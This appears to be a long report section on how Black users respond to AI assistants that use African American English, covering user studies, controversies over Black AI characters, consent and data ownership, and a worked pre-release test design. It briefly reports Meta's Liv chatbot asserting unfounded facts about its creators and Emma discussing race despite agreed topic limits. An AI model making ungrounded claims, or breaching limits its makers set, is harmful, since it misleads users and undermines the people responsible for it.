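*Not Like Us, Hunty*, by Basoah and colleagues, was much larger and measured what people did as well as what they thought. Its 498 participants were Black Americans on Prolific who said they used AAE frequently and were confident they understood it. Each watched two videos of less than a minute, one of people passing basketballs and one of a card trick. After each video, they were asked ten hard questions about details, such as the colour of a woman's watch.

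A simulated assistant offered to help with every question. It wrote in mainstream English after one video, with openings such as "Of course, I think it's", and in AAE after the other, with openings such as "Fa sho, I feel like it's". The sentence stopped before the answer, so participants had to decide from the wording alone whether to use the assistant's response or work out the answer themselves. They believed they would gain points for relying on a correct response and lose points for relying on a wrong one.

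The researchers based their statistics on the 399 people who said the AAE assistant "definitely" sounded like AAE and the mainstream assistant "not at all". These participants accepted 72 per cent of the mainstream assistant's suggestions and 68 per cent of the AAE assistant's. They also trusted the mainstream assistant more, were more satisfied with it and found it less frustrating. Both assistants gave them about the same sense of social presence, meaning human warmth and sociability.

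The researchers reported the size of these differences as Cohen's d:

- d = difference between the two averages ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation shows how much people's scores vary. For reliance, the unrounded averages differ by 0.035 and the standard deviation works out at about 0.29, so d is 0.12. By the usual convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

If scores follow a normal curve, d can also be converted into the chance that a randomly chosen person's score for the mainstream assistant is more favourable than another randomly chosen person's score for the AAE assistant. If there were no difference between the two sets of scores, that chance would be 50 per cent.

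| Measure | Cohen's d in favour of mainstream English | Chance of a more favourable score |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | 0.12 | 53% |
| Trust | 0.19 | 55% |
| Satisfaction | 0.20 | 56% |
| Frustration | 0.21 | 56% |

These effects are small. The gap in reliance amounts to one extra suggestion accepted in every 28 questions. It is probably not due to chance, because 399 people tried both assistants, but a company could hardly notice it in any one customer's behaviour.

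When participants had to pick one assistant, 70 per cent chose the mainstream one. The paper reports this as a d of 0.44, which looks much stronger than the other four figures but isn't directly comparable with them because it measures the distance from an even split. A forced choice also counts a slight preference as much as a strong one, so small differences in ratings can produce a clear majority. About 120 of the 399 participants chose the AAE assistant, and a company that looked only at the majority would overlook them.

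All 498 participants could explain their choice. Those who liked the AAE assistant said it was "more fun to interact with" or "felt more like me talking". The researchers labelled 44 comments as saying that the AAE assistant resonated with the participant, and only about 1 per cent of comments as saying this about the mainstream one.

Others thought that the AAE assistant sounded "like a joke". One person disliked the idea of an AI talking this way, especially if the programmer wasn't Black. Another said that the mainstream assistant sounded intelligent while the AAE one didn't seem to know "proper English". But most of the objections were about suitability rather than offence. Complaints of disrespect made up only 1.4 per cent of comments, and people more often praised the mainstream assistant for being easy to understand (78 comments) or formal (58).

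### Do Black users reject AAE from machines?

The most straightforward reading of the two experiments is that Black users do not want machines to write AAE. The results have at least seven other possible explanations, and each experiment can rule out only some of those.

| Other explanation | Finch and colleagues | Basoah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The AAE was a poor imitation | Not excluded | Not excluded |
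| Mainstream English suits factual tasks | Partly excluded | Not excluded |
| People are used to mainstream machines | Not excluded | Not excluded |
| People have learnt that AAE is improper | Not excluded | Not excluded |
| There were too few raters | Not excluded | Excluded |
| The raters were observers, not users | Not excluded | Partly excluded |
| The replies were stock phrases | Excluded | Not excluded |

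Poor imitation is the most important of these. Raters thought the light and medium chatbot replies were mostly grammatical and mostly kept their meaning, so gross errors can't explain why those replies lost. But a grammatical sentence can still sound like an imitation, and neither experiment included AAE written by a person for the same situation. If AAE speakers also preferred mainstream English to a fluent speaker's replies, the case against AAE from machines would be far stronger.

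The stock phrases in the video experiment were particularly weak. GPT-4 translated them, and the researchers kept those that at least four out of five checkers identified as AAE. The checkers could be of any background, and they were asked to name the dialect, not whether anyone would talk like that, which favours conspicuous phrases. Asked about the colour of a woman's watch, the AAE assistant began "Yo, I'm kinda sure it be". This misuses habitual "be", since the watch had one colour in one video.

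Some translations also sounded less certain than the originals. For example, "I'm fairly certain" became "kinda certain". In the earlier research that supplied the confidence phrases, people relied on answers beginning "I would lean it's" 32 per cent of the time, and on those beginning "I'm fairly sure it's" 68 per cent of the time. A slight loss of confidence in a few of the ten phrases could therefore account for a gap of 3.5 percentage points in reliance, even if dialect had no effect.

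The chatbot experiment avoids this problem because the models translated whole replies in context. It also covered more than factual tasks. But the researchers averaged the results over all five topics, which could hide a preference for AAE from a companion if participants disliked it from a doctor. This is a real possibility because Black Americans in Sandoval and colleagues' survey wanted different things from different tools.

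Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, measured how far chatbots adapt to the person writing to them. They wrote 287 requests in several varieties of English and compared the chatbots' replies with their replies to mainstream versions of the same requests. A score of 1 means the replies differed as much as the requests did, and 0 means they didn't differ at all. Five widely used chatbots scored at most 0.009 for African American English, compared with 0.09 to 0.21 for British spelling and 0.12 to 0.50 for Nigerian Pidgin.

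Most AAE speakers have therefore had almost no chance to get used to a chatbot that answers in AAE. One participant in the video experiment said that the mainstream assistant sounded "like an actual AI". Finch and colleagues also suspect that familiarity contributed to the preference for mainstream English, and suggest that preferences might change with exposure. They might equally harden once the novelty wore off. Both experiments measured first impressions, so they don't show which is more likely.

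Basoah and colleagues ran the same experiment with 487 speakers of Queer slang, who were presumably just as used to mainstream chatbots. That group split almost exactly evenly between the two assistants and trusted them equally. This seems to count against habit as the whole explanation, since habit should have made them lean towards mainstream English as well.

The two groups' results are hard to compare, though, because the researchers changed more of the wording in the AAE version. In the Queer slang version, they changed only the greeting, so "Hello there, I think it's" became "Hello superstar, I think it's". In the AAE version, they also changed the statement of confidence, so the AAE speakers may have reacted to weaker-sounding answers that the other group never saw. The reliance gaps were similar, at 3.5 points for AAE and 2.5 for Queer slang, although the second was not statistically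 significant.

Stigma surely affects some people's answers, as the comment about "proper English" shows. Such open remarks were rare, but a participant who calls mainstream English "professional" may be expressing the same learned stigma more politely. The student raters are a slightly better test. They used AAE by choice in several parts of their lives, so they can hardly have despised it. They may still have thought it wrong for a doctor or a shop assistant, and their ratings can't show whether that view came from stigma or from an ordinary sense of what suits the setting.

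### Observers, users and older adults

The students judged conversations between a chatbot and somebody else. Bokkahalli Satish, Teleki and colleagues (2026) found in *From Seeing it to Experiencing it* that judging someone else's conversation instead of one's own can change the scores. In one study, 24 people read questions aloud and then heard an AI's reply, sometimes after software had converted their question into a voice with another accent or gender. In a second study, 19 other people listened to recordings of such exchanges.

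When the replies were harmless, people who had taken part with a converted voice rated their acceptability 3.73 out of 5, compared with 3.27 for the observers. Their trust was higher by a similar amount. But they rated a troubling reply to a question about housing far lower than the observers did, at 1.17 compared with 3.44. Being addressed seems able to push ratings in either direction. None of the accents was African American and the researchers had chosen the replies in advance, so the results can't be used to correct the students' scores. But they do show that an observer's mild approval is a poor guide to how a user would feel.

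The speech results also leave a gap in age because they come from eight students, and collecting many ratings from the same eight people does not make them more typical. In *Voice and Choice*, Maxim, Cooks and colleagues (2025) worked with Black adults aged 45 to 75 to design a virtual health assistant that encourages screening for colorectal cancer. They offered 317 people a choice of a Black or white assistant, male or female, and found strong support for the Black female assistant.

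The same researchers then showed 106 people a scripted video of the Black female assistant, with either a recorded human voice or a synthetic one that matched its pitch, pitch variation and speed. The two groups' intentions to get screened were equivalent. In an earlier experiment with a white male assistant, the researchers had made a synthetic voice faster and deeper to make it sound more expert. Listeners rated its information as slightly more accurate, 4.19 against 4.05 out of 5, but were no more likely to plan a screening.

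That research did not test AAE wording, but it suggests that people other than students would also choose a Black assistant. Users may still object to how a particular Black assistant is portrayed. In *A randomized factorial experiment to optimize the design* (2026), which tested a text chatbot for breast cancer screening, one participant found the Black avatar "very relatable". Another appreciated the effort but called it "a little stereotypical", because not all women of color have natural hair and big hoop earrings.

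### Live spoken conversation

One experiment put a Black-sounding assistant into live conversation. In *Exploring How Agent Voice Accents Shape Human-AI Collaboration in K-12 Group Learning* (Ravi, Stevens and colleagues, 2026), 33 teachers worked in groups of three with an assistant called Phoenix, which spoke through a laptop on the table. Its voice was African American, Indian or British, depending on the group. The teachers chatted with Phoenix about fruit, then ranked the items they would save from a sinking ship and suggested others. GPT-4.1 mini wrote Phoenix's replies and was not told which voice would read them, so the accent was the only Black feature of the assistant's speech.

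The teachers then rated Phoenix's competence, manners and personality, and their ratings did not differ significantly between the voices. Their drawings of Phoenix differed more: five of the six people who heard the Black voice drew a human being, while nine of the ten who heard the British one drew a machine. One teacher in a Black-voice group imagined a woman in a suit with a briefcase and "lawyer vibes", whereas listeners to one of Siri's voices imagined a funny young Southerner.

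The recordings also showed how trust changed during a conversation, which ratings of finished conversations would miss. One group using the Black voice gradually began to treat Phoenix as an authority and waited for it to approve their list. Phoenix then got their ranking wrong and kept repeating the mistake after they corrected it. They laughed at it, called it an "idiot" and lost interest. The researchers think trust collapsed because the group had never settled what Phoenix's role was. A group that treated the British voice as a simple tool was more forgiving of mistakes.

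The experiment is weak evidence that accent caused the difference in trust. A fault left two of the four Black-voice groups without sound, so only six people heard the voice. A different researcher ran the sessions for each accent, and the difference in trust comes from one group per voice. More importantly, only one of the 33 teachers was African American, so the experiment provides almost no evidence of how Black users would respond. It does show that researchers can study a Black voice in live conversation.

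It also didn't test an assistant that adapts its wording as the conversation goes on, which Finch and colleagues suggest might work better than a fixed strength of AAE. Kou and colleagues have trained a small open model to do something like this in text. They rewarded it for using about as much dialect as the user had, and for staying in mainstream English with people who wrote that way. The model moved closer to its users' dialects, with no detectable increase in dialect for users who wrote in mainstream English. When the researchers rewarded only the use of dialect, the model used too much of it, including with people who hadn't used any. Kou and colleagues leave it to the speakers of a dialect to decide whether a model should answer in it at all.

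A test of this would need AAE speakers of different ages to talk to an assistant themselves over several weeks. Half would hear a Black voice and half a standard American one. Within each half, some would get mainstream wording and others light AAE based on replies that fluent speakers wrote. This would separate the effect of the voice from the effect of the words, and the later weeks would show whether people's first reactions lasted.

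Until someone runs that experiment, the best-supported choice for users who pick a Black voice in a spoken assistant is mainstream wording. Light AAE is reasonable as a separate option, because a substantial minority liked even the clumsy version in the video experiment. There is no good case for heavy AAE, which did worst in both text and speech.

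## Public disputes over Black AI characters, consent and ownership

A Black voice with mainstream wording can do well with test listeners and still draw public criticism. Between January 2025 and November 2026, three AI characters meant to be Black women drew angry coverage. Critics of one mostly disliked how it talked, while critics of the other two mainly wanted to know who had decided to make the character a Black woman, and for whose benefit.

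### Where "digital blackface" comes from

In minstrel shows, white performers wore blackface, darkening their faces to caricature Black people for a paying audience. Joshua Lumpkin Green applied the term to video games in a 2006 master's thesis, *Digital Blackface*. Lauren Michele Jackson popularized the phrase "digital blackface" with a 2017 Teen Vogue essay about reaction GIFs, the short looping clips people post to show a feeling. She objected that non-Black people often used clips of Black people to express exaggerated emotion.

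The phrase applies most clearly when a person does the imitating. The company Mursion used white actors to voice animated characters of colour in workplace sensitivity training. Employees complained to BuzzFeed News that some of these actors mimicked Black dialect, according to Futurism. Three workers independently described a white actor using the n-word in character, according to Black Enterprise, and Apryl Williams, a University of Michigan professor, called the practice "just blackface". Mursion's chief executive acknowledged that the company had failed to hire Black actors for the roles but denied knowing about the slur.

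With an AI character, several parties may share the work of the Mursion actor. A language model can write the words, a Black performer can supply the voice, and a company with no Black staff can own the result. People may accept one part of this arrangement and object to another.

### Liv

In early January 2025, users noticed Instagram accounts that Meta had set up for AI characters. One was for Liv, whose profile described her as a proud Black queer mother of two. The profile also identified Liv as an AI managed by Meta, according to Rolling Stone, as cited in EDGE Media Network's *Meta's AI Chatbots, Now Being Deleted, Included a 'Black Queer Momma'*. The account included AI-generated pictures of a girl in a ballet costume and a scene at an ice rink, suggesting that Liv had a real family.

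Karen Attiah, then a columnist for The Washington Post, asked the chatbot about its creators and posted the conversation on the social network Bluesky. The chatbot answered that nearly all of them were white men and none were Black. The thread spread widely, and many people took the answer as a confession.

Liv's claim about its creators was not evidence of who built it. A language model writes a likely continuation of the conversation, and a question about the lack of Black creators makes an apologetic reply likely whether or not it is true. The model would have accurate information about the team's makeup only if somebody had put it in the training data or instructions, which developers have little reason to do. Asking the same question in several new conversations would be a partial check, because changing numbers would show that the model was making them up. Consistent numbers would not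 confirm the claim, since a model can repeat the same mistake. The claim may have been true, but only Meta or people who worked there could confirm it.

Meta told reporters that the characters came from a test it had begun in 2023 and that people had managed the accounts. It said it was removing them because a bug prevented users from blocking them. This explanation did not address Attiah's question. A company that releases a Black character should expect people to ask who made it, and can give the assistant a short, accurate answer with a link to public credits. If the company would be embarrassed to publish those credits, there is a problem that users are likely to notice too.

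### The FYI.AI radio host

The musician will.i.am showed a different character at the SXSW festival in March 2025, during a session run by the chipmaker Qualcomm. His company makes FYI.AI, an app for organising creative projects. The app includes radio stations with AI hosts that listeners can talk to. One host, "Flowing with the vibes", was supposed to be a young Black woman.

Mashable's original report, reposted as *Qualcomm and Will.i.ams FYI.AI has a digital blackface problem* (2025), quoted the host promising to "keep it real" and boasting of "always bringing that authenticity", as well as its greeting, "Chaaa, what's up my peeps!" The reporter thought it sounded like a corporation trying much too hard to mimic Black culture.

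Neither line contains any of the grammatical features that researchers count, such as habitual "be", a missing copula or multiple negation, so a feature count would have given the host a score of zero. The problem is that the host talks about being authentic, which people seldom do in ordinary conversation. A Black listener who read the script beforehand could have quickly pointed this out.

will.i.am is Black and founded the company, so the usual meaning of digital blackface, an imitation by people who are not Black, doesn't fit well. He said the aim was to enhance culture, not replace it, and to give people AI that spoke to them naturally. A later version of the article, which survives as Creative Collaboration's *Will.i.am’s FYI.AI unveils AI personas at SXSW* (2025), dropped the accusation of digital blackface and gained a note that the column was the author's opinion. It kept the judgment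 that the host felt "overly scripted". That seems about right, because a Black founder can also approve a caricature. Qualcomm (2025) mentioned a bilingual conversation with one of the AI personalities in its own account of the session, but not this host's slang.

The company had already been working on a similar AI, called FYIelicia. Miami New Times reported that the unreleased AI's personality was meant to reflect "inner-city America", and that will.i.am wanted people of colour to be better represented in technology. Linguists made a similar choice in the 1960s, when they treated the speech of inner-city youth as authentic Black speech.

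### Emma

Emma is the hardest of the three cases because its makers avoided several of the earlier mistakes. The Seattle company Nuance Labs released Emma, a video character that looks and sounds like a young Black American woman, on 9 November 2026. Anyone can talk to it in a web browser, except in a few places such as Illinois and Texas. Three former Apple researchers founded the company in early 2025, and it had recently raised $50 million (Schlosser, 2026, *Seattle’s Nuance Labs raises $50M to give AI models human expression*).

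Emma's face reacts while the user is still speaking. It can squint, look away and back, or blink slowly for emphasis. Nuance Labs' *Meet Emma, the First Nuplex Persona* (2026) compares the timing of Emma's replies with that of people answering 1,785 questions in recorded conversations. The two overlapped 89 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for the next closest system.

The character's face and voice come from Courtney Goffney, a 29-year-old actress and dancer who won the part through an audition. She worked with Nuance Labs on how the character listens and reacts. The company wanted one person's mannerisms because averaging many people gives a muted result, and with AI faces, "Optimize for a label and you get a cartoon." Basing the character on one person is a good way to avoid flattening, and much better than typing "African American woman" into a voice generator.

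It did not prevent a dispute, and within a week Black Enterprise had published *Critics Call Nuance Labs' AI Avatar 'Emma' Digital Blackface* (Hill, 2026). *A tech lab has put its latest AI service avatar online* (Frances-White, 2026) cites a BBC report that clips of Emma had about 70 million views in the first week, and that most of them showed people mocking its malfunctions. In one popular clip, a user got Emma to say the letter A 100 times, and the voice lurched between a growl and a squeal.

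Much of the criticism concerned the work planned for Emma, which includes customer service. *Emma AI Is Creepy as Hell. People Keep Talking to it Anyway* (Courquet-Lesaulnier, 2026) connects this work to the Mammy, a stock figure of a Black woman who exists to comfort and serve white people. It also quotes the critic Rebecca Carroll, who called the wish to simulate a conversation with a Black woman "weird and gross" and added, "Leave us out of it." Frances-White points out that white actors had 76.9 per cent of the leading roles in Hollywood films in 2025, and asks why a company making service avatars would begin with a Black woman and an Indian American one. The second avatar, Nora, is based on the actress Brinda Dixit. Two characters are too few to establish a pattern, but the question is reasonable.

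Others asked who had decided that Emma's face should be Black. Nuance Labs said it considered more than 200 performers and that the actress chose the name Emma herself. In *Emma AI and Digital Blackface*, Jalloh (2026) accepts that the actress agreed to the work and was paid for it, but objects that the company had not said who was involved in the decision. Frances-White cites an Ebony report that the team apparently has no Black women. Jalloh argues that outsiders can't check a company's hiring, so they will draw conclusions from its silence.

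Newsweek asked Nuance Labs for comment and reported no reply (Skinner, 2026, *She Licensed Her Face to Nuance Labs. Then AI Emma Went Viral*). The company has said that it will not clone anyone without clear permission (Reed, 2026, *Emma Ai*). That statement addresses Goffney's consent, which few of the critics disputed.

Goffney sounds pleased. She told Newsweek that the clips were "very hilarious" and that she would consider similar work, although strangers had begun to recognise her in public and she wanted people to understand that she and Emma were separate. Her view matters a lot in judging whether the company treated her fairly, but it can't settle whether other Black women should be happy with the result, because she licensed only her own likeness.

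Goffney had also asked for limits on what Emma could discuss, including politics, race and religion. "She is not going to talk about that with you," she said in a TikTok video that Courquet-Lesaulnier quotes. But when Frances-White asked about the humiliation of Black women, Emma answered at length and referred to cruelty aimed at "a face like mine". Either the limit was narrower than Goffney described or it failed. Frances-White also asked why most avatars are women, and Emma gave a fluent theory about whom people are comfortable hearing back from. That answer is no better as evidence about the industry than Liv's answer was about Meta.

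### When the imitation is accurate

In the conversation that Frances-White printed, Emma's wording is ordinary mainstream English, and its voice comes from a Black woman. A more accurate accent would not have satisfied Carroll. Several arguments support the view that even an accurate imitation can do harm.

The most concrete dispute is about money. When Baugh phoned landlords in Woodside, he got fewer than half as many appointments speaking AAE as he did speaking mainstream English. A company can profit from an accent that still keeps real speakers from getting a flat, and the more accurate the voice, the more valuable it may be. Paying Black performers and advisers reduces the unfairness but doesn't remove it, since most of the people who face this discrimination will never be offered a contract.

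Elam argues in the Yale Journal of Law & Technology that AI systems turn race into data points and so revive old schemes that sorted people into types by supposed physical traits. Collecting more inclusive data can't fix this, because the systems would still sort people into categories, only finer ones. The argument is strongest against a product labelled "African American voice" and weaker against a voice that represents one named woman from one city. It is also a reason to describe the speaker in a voice menu and leave race out of the accent list, though that would make it harder for users to find a Black voice if they want one.

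Frances-White thinks that videos of people humiliating a Black-looking avatar will probably make some viewers more likely to dehumanise Black women. She has no experiment to support this prediction, but a company does not need to wait for one before it lets the character end an abusive conversation or stops promoting clips in which people torment it.

### The harm of leaving Black voices out

If companies responded to these disputes by making every assistant sound white, they would cause a different harm. The default voices of assistants are already white women's, as an essay on the blog Sounding Out! notes when discussing Google's decision to offer the actress Issa Rae's voice. A ban on Black voices would not help the man in Weinberg and colleagues' study who had gone 31 years without hearing a synthesizer that sounded like him, or the students in Finch and colleagues' experiment who preferred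 a Black voice.

These harms affect different people, so counting supporters on each side can't settle the dispute. A user who needs a voice to speak for himself has a stronger claim than a company that wants a friendlier sales agent. For a general assistant, the best compromise is to make Black voices available to anyone who chooses them and not to assign one to a service role by default. Rae's voice had a further advantage because Google told users whose it was. They were hearing a known performer who had recorded her lines in a studio, so they didn't have to guess what sort of Black woman the company had imagined.

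This would not answer every objection. Carroll wants no simulated Black women at all, and some of the writing-tool users thought AAE should stay within Black communities. A company that consults people with these views has to be willing to hear that it should drop the product.

### Black-led assistants

Many people judge the same words differently when Black people control the product. Aisha, a chatbot that the nonprofit Onyx Impact planned to launch in June 2026, is a good test of this. Onyx Impact's founder, Esosa Osa, argues that AI "reflects whoever built it" and that Black people had to be involved. The Washington Informer describes a demonstration in which Osa asked what to have for dinner and Aisha, in a voice like a Black woman's, suggested jerk chicken with rice and peas.

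She then asked Aisha and ChatGPT how to talk to her son about interactions with the police. Both gave advice on how to behave, but Aisha assumed, unprompted, that she was Black.

From a general assistant, both replies would be risky. Automatic dialect detection is so likely to offend because it guesses at a user's race, and recommending jerk chicken could seem like stereotyping. Assuming that the user is Black is much safer in Aisha, because people choose it knowing that it puts Black identity first. Authorship therefore changes the judgment, but the user's choice accounts for part of the change. The dinner suggestion could still treat Black users as all alike, since jerk chicken is Jamaican and most African Americans are not.

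Black-owned companies also have only partial control over such products. Aisha's makers train it on their own simulated conversations and prioritise Black news outlets in web searches, but they pass complicated questions to Anthropic's Claude. Latimer likewise builds on general models from larger companies. Its founder, John Pasmore, named it after the Black inventor Lewis Latimer and signed an agreement to use the archive of the New York Amsterdam News, a Black newspaper. A Black-owned company can choose such an assistant's sources and how it is presented, but the assistant still depends on what the underlying model has learnt about AAE, so it needs the same tests as any other.

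### Who owns the speech

For Project Elevate Black Voices, Google and Howard University, a historically Black university in Washington, DC, recorded about 600 hours of speech from AAE speakers in 32 states, nearly four times as much as CORAAL contains. When they announced the dataset in 2025, they said that Howard, not Google, would own it and control its licensing. They also said that researchers at historically Black colleges and universities would get access first and that Google could use the recordings to improve its products.

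Black users want better speech recognition more than they want assistants that imitate them. Hill (2026), in *Howard University And Google Are Teaching AI To Understand Black Voices*, reported in October that the two partners were using the dataset to improve recognition. The important result is the change in the error rate for AAE speakers on Google's products, measured on people whose recordings were not in the training data.

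Howard's ownership gives a Black institution the power to refuse a customer, which people whose audio is scraped from the web never have. But the university and the speakers may disagree. Someone who is glad to help phones recognise her grandmother's speech may not want her own recording to train a synthetic voice, and clean recordings could serve either purpose. A licence should therefore treat recognition and synthesis as separate uses, and speakers should be asked about each.

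The same difficulty affects older collections. For their experiment, Finch and colleagues cloned the voice of a woman from CORAAL's Atlanta interviews. Agreeing to tell linguists about one's life is very different from agreeing to become the voice of a chatbot, so a company that wanted to sell such a clone would have to ask the speaker for consent, even if it had already licensed the recordings.

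Famous performers have more power to object. Morgan Freeman told the Guardian in 2025 that people who imitated his voice with AI and left him out were robbing him, and that his lawyers were very busy. His production company has since begun using AI in filmmaking, according to *Morgan Freeman's Production Company Turns To AI After Unauthorized Voice Cloning* (Michelle, 2026). This is consistent with his complaint, which was about copying without permission or payment.

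Freeman can also appeal to laws in many US states that give people some control over commercial uses of their identity. In 2024, Tennessee explicitly extended its protection to AI imitations of voices. These laws protect a particular person's voice but give AAE speakers as a group no right over the dialect, so a company can legally copy a community's way of speaking as long as it doesn't copy a particular person. Any protection for the group has to come from contracts, institutions such as Howard, or the company's own rules.

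### What a team should be able to document

A team should write down its answers to four questions before release, while it can still change them. Emma is a useful example because much about it is public.

| Question | What the record should contain | What is public about Emma |
|---|---|---|
| Whom did the team consult? | Each person's role, the date, the advice and what changed as a result | Goffney helped shape the character; who decided it should be Black remains unclear |
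| Who could refuse? | Who could stop the release, and what the performer can veto | Goffney chose the name and asked for limits on topics |
| Whom did the company pay? | Fees for performers, advisers, raters and speakers, and any payment for later use | Jalloh reports that the actress received payment |
| Which uses are barred? | Forbidden topics, roles and buyers, with tests of each limit | Emma may not claim to be human |

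IBM's guideline was to involve African Americans in every part of the process, but consultation is weak if a panel can only rank candidates and cannot reject the project. At least one Black person with no financial stake in the launch should be able to delay it, and the company should record whether anyone tried. The company should also pay the panel, which IBM did not do, because the panel provides expertise the company lacks.

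A performer's few days in the studio can produce a voice that is used for years. A single fee may be fair for one product over a fixed period, but it is much harder to defend if the company can later put the voice in an advertisement or sell it to another business. Jalloh raises this concern about Emma, since a licence signed today doesn't cover everything a future owner might use the face to say. The contract can require new permission and a new fee for each new use.

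A performer's limits on how their voice is used also have to hold in conversations with users. If a performer has ruled out talk about race, testers should spend an afternoon trying to draw the assistant into it, as Frances-White easily did. The contract should specify what happens when a limit fails, and whether a performer who leaves can make the company delete the voice or only stop selling it.

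## A worked test before release

A signed contract and a list of paid advisers don't show whether the finished assistant sounds respectful to the people who will use it. Suppose a group of clinics wants to release a voice assistant that phones patients about their blood pressure. This example and its scores are invented, but the arithmetic works for any similar product.

The clinics are in Georgia, Michigan and the Washington, DC, area, and most of the patients are over 50. Patients choose a voice when they sign up. One is a Black woman's voice, built from an actor's recordings, and patients can separately turn on light AAE wording. The team has already counted dialect features in the text, and in a blind test Black listeners recognised the voice as Black.

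### What would stop the release

A test should address the claim its makers want to support, with listeners like the people who will use the product, according to Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues (2025), in *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech*. The clinics' claim is that Black patients will find the assistant no more mocking than a Black speaker who gives the same information, and that its light AAE is about as strong as hers. The team writes this down before anyone hears a recording, together with the results that would stop the release:

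- The assistant's mockery score might be more than 0.25 points worse than the actor's, on a scale from -2 to +2. This applies to all listeners together and to those over 50 alone.
- Its AAE is clearly stronger or weaker than hers.
- A reply in AAE changes the medical meaning.
- Listeners find a mocking reply in a random sample of 300 conversations.

A misplaced habitual "be" could cause the medical failure. "Your pressure high today" describes one reading, but "your pressure be high" means it is usually high, which a patient could take as a diagnosis.

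If the AAE is the only part that fails, the clinics can still release the Black voice with mainstream wording. They should agree on this fallback beforehand too, because a team with a launch date will be tempted to excuse a bad result.

### Separating the voice from the words

The team prepares 100 short exchanges between a patient and the assistant. It records each exchange in the new Black voice and in the clinics' current mainstream voice, using both mainstream English and light AAE with each voice, which makes four versions. This two-by-two factorial design lets the team measure how much of a reaction comes from the voice, how much comes from the dialect, and whether one changes the effect of the other.

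Listeners judge the same voice differently when its words change. In *Sexualised synthetic personas encode and amplify gendered power asymmetries through voice* (2026), people chose adjectives for flirtatious ElevenLabs voices. When the female voices read a flirtatious script, 57 per cent of the adjectives were sexualised, compared with 36 per cent when the same voices read the Rainbow Passage. For the male voices, the figure fell further, from 46 to 18 per cent.

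Invented scores for how much listeners would like to use the assistant, out of five, show how to read the design:

| Voice | Mainstream wording | Light AAE | Effect of AAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current mainstream voice | 3.4 | 2.7 | -0.7 |
| New Black voice | 3.7 | 3.6 | -0.1 |
| Effect of the Black voice | +0.3 | +0.9 | |

Averaged over both voices, AAE lowers ratings by 0.4 points, but nearly all of that loss comes from AAE in the mainstream voice, a combination nobody plans to release. A team that looked only at the average might drop AAE. *Finding A Voice* could not have detected this pattern because it had no mainstream voice with AAE wording. Detecting it reliably takes about twice as many ratings per version as detecting an equally large difference between two versions.

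The test uses only one voice of each kind, so the results apply to those two voices and not to Black voices in general. Cooper and colleagues warn that ratings can also depend on how much a listener likes the speaker. That is acceptable here because the clinics are choosing between these two voices.

The actor provides two more versions, one in which she reads the mainstream replies and one in which she gives the same information in her own AAE. She shouldn't read the language model's AAE aloud, because any mockery in its wording would raise both her score and the assistant's, and the comparison wouldn't show it.

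The actor's recordings need the same care as the synthetic ones. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026) notes that synthetic speech has scored as more natural than human speech in some tests. It attributes this to careless design, such as using human clips that were cut badly from longer recordings or spoilt by background noise. The actor therefore records each exchange separately in a studio, and the team matches the loudness of all the clips.

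The last version is a deliberate caricature, made with help from the team's Black advisers, with heavy AAE, odd pronunciations and stock phrases. The team includes it to check that the test can detect mockery at all. Drug trials meant to show that a new medicine is no worse than an old one have the same problem. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) explains in its draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) that an insensitive trial makes two treatments look more alike than they are. It considers a trial with a third group, on placebo, scientifically the best way to compare them.

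The caricature is a control that shows whether the test can detect mockery. If listeners don't rate it at least half a point more mocking than the actor's AAE, the team can't interpret the other mockery scores and has to redesign the test.

That can happen even when the differences are real. *Pairwise Evaluation of Accent Similarity in Speech Synthesis* (2025) asked listeners which of two systems came closer to an Edinburgh accent. A simple version of the test found no meaningful difference, even with screened listeners. Giving listeners transcripts helped, and the best design produced a 64 per cent preference for one system. A small pilot would show the clinics whether their questions work before they pay for the full test.

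### Who listens

The team recruits 350 Black adults and randomly assigns 50 to each of the seven versions. In each group, 35 people are over 50, about a third come from each region, and half are women. Everyone states whether they speak AAE. Online panels may not supply enough older people. The respondents to the survey by Sandoval and colleagues, recruited through Prolific, had an average age of 34. The clinics could also recruit through patient groups and churches, and should invite extra people in case some drop out.

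Each person hears 20 of the 100 exchanges, so every exchange gets about ten ratings per version. IBM's results varied so much from clip to clip that ten sentences were too few.

The test would need fewer people if everyone heard all seven versions, but *Crowdsourcing MUSHRA Tests in the Age of Generative Speech Technologies* (2025) advises against asking online listeners to compare more than six at once. The paper bases that limit on experience and says it needs more research. A better reason for separate groups is that almost anything would sound respectful after the caricature.

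Online listening suits this product because patients will also hear it on their own phones, but some participants will not pay attention. *How Should We Evaluate Naturalness for Synthetic Speech with a Foreign Accent?* (2026) dealt with this by adding two very unnatural clips to each set and keeping only listeners who gave both a low score. The clinics can do the same with badly distorted audio. They shouldn't use the caricature, because that would also exclude attentive listeners who tolerated it and so select the panel by opinion.

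### How many ratings the mockery test needs

A finding of "no significant difference" would not show that the assistant is as respectful as the actor, but researchers often treat such a result as evidence of no difference. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) found 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", nearly all of which relied on a non-significant result.

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. It starts by assuming that the assistant is at least 0.25 points worse than the actor, and the assistant passes only if the data make that implausible. The number of independent ratings needed for each version is:

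- Ratings = 2 × (1.645 + 0.842)² × 1.1² ÷ 0.25² ≈ 240

The 1.645 gives an assistant that is really 0.25 points worse than the actor at most a 5 per cent chance of passing. The 0.842 gives an assistant exactly as good as the actor an 80 per cent chance. The 1.1 is the assumed standard deviation of the ratings.

Twenty ratings from one person are not independent, because some people give harsher scores than others. If any two ratings from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the team has to multiply the total by the design effect:

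- Design effect = 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.9

The test then needs 240 × 2.9, or 696 ratings. At 20 ratings per person, that is about 35 people per version, which is above the minimum suggested by Wester, Valentini-Botinhao and Henter. In *Are we using enough listeners?*, they found that results from one large speech competition became stable only with more than 30 listeners. More than 60 per cent of the papers they checked from a 2014 conference had used fewer than 20.

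The figure of 35 depends on assumptions that the pilot should check. Changing one at a time gives these results:

| Assumption | Listeners per version |
|---|---|
| As planned | 35 |
| 2.5% chance of passing a bad assistant, as in EMA's draft | 45 |
| Standard deviation of 1.3 | 49 |
| Correlation of 0.3 within each person's ratings | 81 |
| Assistant really 0.1 points worse than the actor | 97 |

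The last row matters most to a company that expects to pass. With 35 listeners per version, an assistant 0.1 points worse than the actor, which is within the limit, would pass only 44 per cent of the time.

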